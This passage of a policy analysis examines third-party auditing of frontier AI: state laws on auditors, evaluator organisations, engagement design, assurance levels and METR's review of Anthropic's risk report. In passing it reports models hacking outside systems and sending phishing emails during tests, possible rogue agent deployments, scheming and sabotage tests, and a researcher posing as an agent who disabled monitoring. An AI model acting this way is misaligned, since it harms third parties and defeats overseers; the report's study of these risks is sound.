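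Legislators removed the commission, the two tiers and the legal protection. A court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. This gives developers much less reason to opt in, but a guaranteed defence could have protected a developer for passing an easy test.

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must specify what applicants for IVO status have to submit, including their proposed benchmarks and methods, and set criteria for deciding who qualifies. By the same date, it must create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The law sets no deadline for designating an IVO, so the first could appear well after January 2028.

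The criteria must cover technical expertise, skill in assessing risk, and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. It must have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. The EU's Code of Practice uses almost the same phrase but also rules out financial dependence, whereas California only requires an IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but not under the Code.

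One definition in SB 813 could make it harder for technical evaluators to register. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits controls needed for compliance with state law. Under another provision, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. A laboratory that only tests models would have to rely on that provision, and it would help if the agency settled the matter in its criteria.

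### California's registry

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

Registration is much easier to get than a licence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, the California laws it works under, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies. It also pays an annual fee. The agency does not examine the auditor's competence, and the text does not expressly allow it to refuse an incompetent applicant. The website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but the law requires registered firms to include their number in advertisements, so some will probably display it prominently.

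The stricter provisions apply once the auditor starts work:

- It may not audit a control or process that it materially designed, built or operated, which deals with self-review.
- It may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- It must report the limits of the audit, including any gaps in access or evidence.
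- It must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

An earlier draft barred auditors from working for the developer until 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period, which weakens it considerably.

Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Most audit work on frontier risks currently has no appropriate standards to follow.

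The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its requirements on independence and the contents of reports, and the agency refers complaints about them to the California Board of Accountancy. The profession's rules on independence are already demanding, so a second set might add little. However, the board has no particular ability to judge whether someone tested a model's safeguards properly.

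The ban on unregistered auditors applies only to covered audits, which examine internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. An uplift trial commissioned to learn what a model can do would not normally qualify, so a firm could sell one without registering. An audit required by Illinois law would probably not qualify either, because California's registration form refers only to California laws. Firms that never register in California could therefore carry out the first compulsory audits of frontier developers based in San Francisco.

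There will be covered work in other areas. SB 1119, a companion chatbot bill that the California legislature passed in the same session, provides for independent audits. A frontier developer could also volunteer for an audit of its compliance with SB 53.

The text sets no specific penalty for an unregistered firm that sells covered audits, although the attorney general could probably sue under California's general unfair competition law. A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

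### Objections from industry and OpenAI's support

Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors should have certified expertise, be legally accountable for misconduct, protect confidential information and follow clear standards.

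This list of gaps was fair, and the final law fills only some of them. Auditors must now follow rules on independence and can lose their registration, but they don't need a certificate of expertise. An earlier draft also restricted the disclosure of confidential information. The final text has no such clause, so developers will have to protect their secrets by contract.

The same groups were less helpful about creating the missing standards. The Chamber said it would oppose SB 813 unless legislators amended it, because seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The criticism was sound, but a process that takes many years will not help auditors in Illinois in 2028. Legislators replaced the commission with working groups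 that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audit reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Other states would have to do the same for the patchwork to disappear.

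OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supported, but reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities. Lehane still prefers federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. A single set of rules would suit OpenAI's business, but the public also has a reason to want one, because state officials cannot easily judge whether an evaluator is fit to handle classified cyber tests or a model's weights.

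### What Virginia's law does

Virginia did not create IVOs in 2026, although some descriptions of its new law suggest that it did. The January version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have added a framework for IVOs to the state's code, under the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, but the bill changed before it was enacted. Legilist's *SB 384* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as enacted but summarises the original plan, including an IVO licence.

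The text that became law, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), orders the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effect it would have. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a framework would cost. It has to study licensing only if it recommends a framework, and in that case it must also decide whether a state agency could run the framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

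Virginia's law directs the commission to evaluate a framework. No organisation can obtain an IVO licence under it, and legislators would have to pass another law to create one. Fathom (2026), which celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO idea through legislation, described the measure the same way.

### Audits will start before the rules on auditors

| Date | Audits | Rules on who may audit |
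|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies are due to have hired auditors under the White House accord | None |
| 1 January 2028 | Compulsory annual audits begin in Illinois | California's criteria for IVOs are due |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois audits enter their second year | California's registry is due, and its ban on unregistered auditors begins |

An auditor hired under the accord could work for two years before California's registry opens. Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, so unless California finishes early, the first Illinois auditors will have signed contracts before seeing those criteria. Illinois's law does not require auditors to meet another state's criteria.

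California's agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, but the ban takes effect that same day. If the registry doesn't open until then, an auditor partway through a covered audit would have to stop until it was registered.

The draft federal Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and supervise IVOs, write their qualification and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences when needed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, developers would need a licensed IVO by mid-2028, before California's registry has to open. CAISI would have less than a year to write the criteria, find applicants and assess them, while also testing models itself.

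### The UK's choice

In September 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms as ways to vouch for AI assurance. It favoured starting with professionals because the other two options need settled standards to check against, and the field had few.

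Even professional certification looked premature to the department, so it planned a consortium to prepare for it by writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The department also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Two months earlier, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen had also treated AI assurance as an emerging profession in *Going pro?* (2025).

Certifying individuals first makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, because skilled evaluators can learn new methods, while accreditation tied to a particular method goes out of date. But an individual's certificate cannot show whether the firm is independent or keeps model weights secure. The UK approach is also too slow for the American deadlines, and its future is uncertain because the government that published it has since left office.

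### Designating early or late

The case for designating auditors early is that buyers and the public cannot easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a cursory one. Quicker rivals may undercut careful firms and drive them out of the market before any official notices the difference in quality. Designation would also give evaluators a reason to invest in secure facilities and specialist staff, because they would know what regulators expected of them.

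Once a government names a few firms, the list can be hard to change. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit rating agencies, whose ratings then counted under its rules. It never published clear criteria for recognising others. Over the next 25 years it added only four more firms, and mergers brought the total back to three. Congress replaced the system in 2006. Designating AI auditors early could produce a similar result, particularly if the criteria reward size or an existing accreditation.

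Official approval can also entrench weak methods. If officials approved a firm because it used a particular set of biology questions, the firm would have little reason to replace them with a harder trial, and developers would learn how to pass. Officials may also be poor judges of evaluators at this stage. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls.

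Waiting also has a drawback, because anyone may claim to be an AI auditor until somebody sets criteria. The trade groups' letter implied that standards should come before compulsory audits. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a law should impose the duty first and regulators should then work out what an adequate assessment is. Illinois has in effect followed that order. It seems better for frontier models, since nobody is likely to pay for serious auditing methods until somebody has to buy an audit. But it also means the first Illinois reports will be experiments, and readers should treat them that way.

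The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, accepts the need for a framework but sets conditions for it. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards more required or expected audits, and that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. The group also wants assessments to address the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that most affect people. It cites as a warning New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. When researchers later checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

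An official list of auditors would not have made the New York law effective, because employers had wide discretion to decide that the law did not apply to them. Naming good auditors achieves little if the law lets companies avoid hiring them or lets a developer choose a trivial question for them to answer.

A sensible compromise is for regulators to designate auditors early, but for narrow tasks and short periods. A regulator could approve one firm to run biology trials, another to attack safeguards and a third to audit internal controls, as OSHA approves laboratories for particular standards. It could base technical approvals on whether a firm finds planted flaws instead of on its size or age, and retest every firm after two years. SB 813 lets the agency do much of this. However, the final text dropped the early draft's three-year term, so unless the agency adds an expiry date, an IVO will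 keep its status until officials find a reason to remove it.

Retesting would cost small evaluators proportionately more than large firms, and could push out the specialists a competence test is meant to reward. A shared testing body could spread the expense. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. One body would be cheaper than a separate test in every state, and every state could accept its results. But an evaluator it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply, so the body would need to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

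## The organisations that do the work today

There is no official list of auditors, so developers choose from the few organisations they already know. In November 2026, OpenAI invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Apollo and Goodfire are companies, and none of the four is an accounting firm.

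### Nonprofit research evaluators

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors pay for most of its work, among them the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AISI. A contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. Its website named at least 25 technical and seven operations staff in November 2026.

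For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, in partnership with their developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By November it had also assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face hack.

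Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that also builds software for analysing what AI agents do. Its first job inside OpenAI is a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, starting in early December 2026. Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

FAR.AI, which leads the EU's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is roughly three times what the EU is spending on its entire six-lot tender, although the money is for research and field-building as well as evaluation. Philanthropists currently do much more than regulators to sustain this part of the supply.

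### Specialist testing companies

Apollo Research began in 2023 and tests for "scheming", where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It spent its first years as a nonprofit project. In December 2024 it was still looking for long-term donors who would each regularly give a seven-figure sum, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

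In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, whose size Apollo did not announce. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director was the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. This protection is modest because the other two directors can outvote the mission director.

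Apollo Research had around 35 people in London, according to a job advertisement from about May 2026. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) listed three more in a new San Francisco office, which the company hoped to expand to more than ten by the end of the year. Besides testing models, the company offers software that monitors AI agents as they work.

Apollo Research's public list of its tests, in *A Science of Scheming*, has 18 entries between August 2024 and October 2026. Thirteen are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of a leading evaluator's work can therefore depend on one developer's release schedule, though the list doesn't show how much anyone paid.

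Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and specialises in cybersecurity. It tests whether models can get past antivirus software or carry out an attack by themselves, and develops defences. Irregular (2025) announced on 17 September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue had reached the millions. It had 25 employees around that time, most of them in Israel, according to the business site CTech. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that Google DeepMind researchers have used its testing platform.

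Irregular also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations, the incidents that led to the EU's questions. A "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the test machines open to the internet. Models from OpenAI and Meta reached real systems through the same flaw, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected.

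Investors who back security companies more generally are a newer source of money. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere to find their weaknesses, raised $140 million in August 2026. That brings the total raised by Alice and Irregular to $220 million. In the high case in the section on laws and pledges, all the engagements would bring in about $70 million a year for all evaluators and auditors combined, so the investors must be expecting many customers besides frontier developers.

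### Accounting and security-audit firms

CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (May 2026) described Schellman, Desai's firm, as the only one of the top 100 accounting firms to specialise in IT audit and cybersecurity. Schellman was the first firm to receive American accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. Its clients include Anthropic and Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants.

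Competitors are following. Sensiba, a smaller accounting firm, has provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1. KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, has so far used the standard as a customer, obtaining a certificate for one of its own AI agents. It says it will join the consortium of security executives who help shape the standard.

Accountants would like more of this work. In July 2025 the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, published a joint paper on accountants' role in AI assurance. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which promoted the paper, describes accountants as "uniquely positioned" to help. They are well placed to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but "uniquely" is a stretch when the task is testing what a model can do.

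### Bodies that write standards and certify agents

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up behind AIUC-1, a standard that covers how an AI agent handles data, the limits on what it may do, how well it resists attack and how prone it is to errors. To certify an agent, testers run it through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and they must repeat the tests at least every quarter, according to Fieldguide (2026). Certificate holders include the legal AI firm Harvey and the coding tool Cursor. On 30 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in their listings on its public registry, which helps businesses choose cloud suppliers.

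The main weakness is who approves the auditors, as a comparison by the cybersecurity specialist Zeltser brings out:

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who oversees the scheme or its auditors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Independent accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls, such as who can reach customers' data | The AICPA |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and safeguards | AIUC itself |

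AIUC benefits when many companies pass its standard, because more certificates make the standard more valuable, but it also has a reason to keep the standard strict, because a few embarrassing failures could make the certificate worthless. With an outside accreditor, buyers wouldn't have to guess which interest had more influence on the standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's own work, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions at OpenAI. This is useful because, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, OpenAI says no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. A reader could compare two evaluators' reports more easily if both listed what they had asked for and what the developer had refused, though AEF-1 does not establish that either evaluator does good work.

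### The skills gap

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, argues in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that policy specialists have not read the auditing profession's literature and that auditors do too little beyond checking processes.

An exercise inside Anthropic shows why technical and auditing skills both matter. A METR researcher spent several weeks there playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. An accountant checking the same software would probably have asked whether it was running, who received its alerts and whether that person had acted on them. If the records were in order, the accountant could have accurately reported that the software operated as the company described, but readers would not have known that a capable agent could switch it off.

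The technical evaluators METR and Apollo publish careful findings, but these are research conclusions without professional accountability. A professional board can take away the licence of an accountant who signs a negligent opinion, but no equivalent body can do that to an evaluator.

Another difference is that accountants need criteria before they begin work, while evaluators often have to invent them. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" the job includes helping clients define what a good result would be. Giving clients this help is sensible in consulting but would compromise an audit.

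The AICPA and AIUC are trying to combine the two skills by pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. In the SOC 2 part, an accountant checks who at the supplier can raise the refund limit and whether staff who leave lose their access. In the AIUC-1 part, testers try to trick the agent into refunding a stranger, and try again with new attacks the next quarter. The bank needs both parts because well-documented controls may not stop the trick, and an agent that resists it today may fail after a careless employee changes its settings.

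Dividing the work is probably the quickest way to close the gap, because few people have both skills and training more takes years. But the offering is for the agents that businesses buy and use. An auditor who has certified fifty refund agents may never have tested an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards off, which requires the developer's permission and specialist knowledge of biology or hacking.

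### The size of the market

The most detailed public estimate of the wider market comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In September 2025 it estimated that the UK's AI assurance market had 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, or about £1.9 million per company. Gross value added is roughly what companies earn from sales minus what they spend on supplies. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

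Very little of this concerns frontier models. The department says that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. AI assurance also includes companies that check recruitment tools for bias or sell software for testing chatbots. Their work is useful, but they could not run an uplift trial on a dangerous model. Fathom cites an even larger figure, the $400 billion spent worldwide on testing, inspection and certification, but that covers ordinary products such as toasters.

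Nobody publishes a count of organisations that can assess frontier models. A generous guess is a few dozen, and fewer still have been trusted with unreleased models by several frontier developers. The forecast for 2035 is even less useful, because it depends on how many ordinary businesses adopt AI. The number of frontier developers could stay at five or ten while the wider market grows eighteenfold.

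### What limits growth

METR, Apollo and Irregular had about 95 staff in total, based on figures from different dates between 2025 and November 2026. If half of them can run tests, the three organisations have fewer than 50 testers. Legally driven demand would require about 15 full-time specialists in the low case and between 72 and 176 in the high cases. The three could therefore meet demand in the low case if they dropped some of their research, but not in the high cases.

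Evaluating models from inside a developer takes many staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, three times the eight assumed earlier for a pre-release test, and would cost $800,000 at $400,000 per specialist a year. If all six signatories of the White House accord wanted the same service at once, Apollo would need 36 people, nearly its whole staff in May.

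Evaluators struggle to hire more staff because developers want the same people and can pay them far more. Covering the range of skills is also difficult. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every evaluator, but a team can test one narrow claim without an expert in every role.

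Some evidence suggests that these organisations can sometimes attract strong candidates. Apollo hired five people in the second half of 2024, and its first choice accepted every time. METR reported in June 2026 that it had hired from top doctoral programmes. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay to do independent work. In 2024 Apollo seems to have been short of money as much as people, which is why its change of legal form matters.

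The cost of computing is a less obvious constraint. Testing an agent on 200 long tasks, ten times each, at an assumed $50 a run would cost $100,000. A nonprofit might be able to pay that once or twice, but not for every release. METR's free access and Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI solve this problem by making the evaluators rely on the developer. Evaluators would find it hard to avoid that reliance even with unlimited funds, because an unreleased model normally runs only on the developer's computers and the developer decides how much access they get.

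Evaluators also need to protect the developer's secrets and keep dangerous models contained. Containment is hard for any evaluator. In August 2026, as Martin notes, the UK AISI reported that an Anthropic model with internet access had sent phishing emails to real software developers during one of the institute's evaluations. A small firm can avoid some of the cost of security by working on the developer's premises and devices, as Transluce will at OpenAI. But OpenAI must first approve each member of Transluce's team, and an evaluator that works only this way will never build a secure laboratory that it could use for another client or a regulator.

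An evaluator of frontier models also has few possible clients, perhaps five to twelve, whereas an accounting firm can train people on thousands of ordinary companies before sending them to a difficult one. Losing one of those few clients hurts, though Apollo's monitoring software and Irregular's security work bring in other buyers.

### Whether AI is easing the shortage

AI can already do part of an evaluator's job. In early 2026, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Building a test environment is often that kind of project, and so is sorting thousands of records to find the few that a person should read. METR has also made Hawk, its system for running evaluations on a very large scale, available to anyone, and at least one government unit uses it.

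None of this has visibly ended the shortage. METR and Apollo were both still adding staff in 2026, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI rather than relying on one person and software. METR found the agents of early 2026 much weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling an adversary, which are the skills a tester needs when a model may be trying to hide something. Agents have improved since, so this partial explanation for the shortage may not last.

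Tests also become less useful as models improve. When Apollo assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. This left Apollo less confident about the limits of the model's abilities, and someone had to write harder tests. AI can help write them, but the progress that makes it better at this also makes the next model harder to test.

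The most capable AI models that an evaluator could use as helpers come from the companies under evaluation. If an evaluator used a developer's current model to judge its next one, it would have to check whether the two shared a blind spot, or whether the current model graded the new one too leniently. Using a rival's model would reduce the problem, but the developer probably would not let its confidential records pass through a competitor's system. An evaluator could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the best of those are some months behind the models it would be checking.

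## What an engagement involves and how far its results hold

An engagement starts with a contract, which should settle what the assessor will examine, what the assessor may see and who controls publication. No standard contract exists for frontier models, so an assessor that forgets to ask for something at this stage may not get it later.

### Scope and criteria

The scope lists the model versions, products, risks and dates that the assessor will cover. A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning a wrong conclusion about a whole company based on a sound examination of one part. Developers usually have many versions of a model, including research copies, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. In the pathogen example, the public version might refuse every dangerous question while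 a copy without safeguards is stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take it and avoid the refusals.

The criteria define what result would disprove the claim, and the parties should write them down before anyone sees any data. For the trial with novices, they need to set the number of volunteers, how each step is scored, and how large a gap between the groups would count as uplift. If they don't set that gap in advance and the group with the model completes 12% more of the task, the developer could dismiss the difference as noise while a critic calls it alarming.

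Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses and produce new evidence, as scientists do. That seems right for loss of control, which has no agreed test, but less so for the pathogen claim, which a developer can restate in testable form. A law like Illinois's also needs an opinion on whether a company complied, which open-ended research doesn't provide.

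### What each kind of access allows

An assessor with only the public interface has the same access as a customer. If the model gives a novice dangerous help, the assessor has shown that the safeguards failed on that occasion. If the model refuses, the assessor learns much less, because the same answer could come from a model with no knowledge of pathogens or from one with extensive knowledge that its safeguards withhold. The developer could also change the model during the tests without telling anyone.

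Testing a version with reduced safeguards helps assessors distinguish what a model knows from what it refuses to say. The gap between this version's test score and the public version's indicates how much protection the safeguards add, and the higher score gives some idea of the danger if they failed. Some assessors also see the model's written reasoning or readings of its internal activity, which help them judge whether it performed as well as it could. The developer might still sell a different version from the one it supplied for testing.

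To check that and learn how the company makes decisions, an assessor needs access to its records and staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. For a review in March, METR (2026) received a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text. An assessor with this material can say whether the company followed its own process, but still depends on staff to mention documents the assessor doesn't know about.

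Working inside the company reduces that dependence. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since October, six METR staff have had company hardware, desks, and almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Deep access also makes the assessor a target. METR (2026) reports that in March, attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Such incidents give developers a fair reason to keep their secrets on their own machines.

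### Running the tests and checking the records

During testing, the developer wants to protect its model and the assessor wants to protect its questions. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which neither side can see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

Test results need careful reading when nothing bad happens. If a model fails a dangerous task n times in a row, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

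1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 failures the limit is 9.5%, and after 300 it is 1%. So an evaluator who tried 30 times and reported "no evidence" of an ability could have missed one that works nearly one time in ten. The formula also holds only if every attempt was as good as a determined misuser's, which is usually an optimistic assumption.

Company records present a different problem, because an assessor can examine only what somebody has found. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR then discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them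 for its model Claude to review, and the company found no more cases of similar or worse severity.

An auditor who checked only the original 141,000 transcripts could have honestly confirmed the wrong number of incidents. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the fourth incident. Auditors should therefore ask how a company assembled its records as well as what they contain, and draw their own sample from the full set where they can.

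### Corrections, the opinion and publication

Before publication, the developer normally gets to read a draft and correct factual errors. It needs this right because outsiders sometimes misread internal documents. But it may also use the review to negotiate over the conclusions.

Publishing both versions, as METR does, is a good way to limit this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the automation of research. Among other problems, the reviewers found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. Anthropic planned changes, so METR published its original review, an updated one and an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. In March, METR (2026) had done the same with two drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can compare the versions to see what the developer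 fixed and whether the reviewers softened anything.

The opinion should list the model versions, dates, criteria and access it is based on, much as Illinois will require. An assessor should also be able to give no opinion. Financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer" when they could not get enough evidence, and an AI assessor who asked for a version without safeguards and never received it should do the same on any question about the model's knowledge.

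Redactions come last, and they can remove most of the informative evidence from a report. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers go faster. METR could disclose the fact of these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

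Anthropic's reason is respectable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere. But without that account, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Cotra argues that published evidence lets other scientists tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a conclusion alone. Letting a regulator read the full version would help if the regulator has staff who understand it.

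### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader needs some quick way to tell a three-week test from a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Time | Access | What an assessor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through a programming interface, plus limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
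| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Parts of the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data, internal safety communications and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
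| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the assessor can find mistakes but mostly has to assume that the company is not trying to deceive. AAL-4 is meant for cases where that assumption is unsafe, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI.

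The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and says the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon. It estimates that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but describes these figures as very uncertain. The earlier CAISI example, with eight specialists working for one month, would cost about $267,000, slightly below the AAL-1 range. The earlier guess for an Illinois audit, with five people working for four months, comes to $667,000, which is below the AAL-2 estimate.

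In January the paper projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027, if investment began soon. METR's position inside Anthropic suggests that at least one company now allows AAL-2-style access.

The scale is weak because it combines time, access and confidence into one level, when the three often don't match. An evaluator may see nearly everything about one subject and nothing about another, or read secret documents without testing any model. A single label would hide these differences, so a regulator that adopted the levels should still require assessors to list what they saw.

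### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers February to July. One section deals with misalignment, where a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. Some concern ability, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern motive, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent most of the remaining kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The company also listed ways it might be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believed.

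Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their contract, which predated METR's desks at Anthropic, let the company redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

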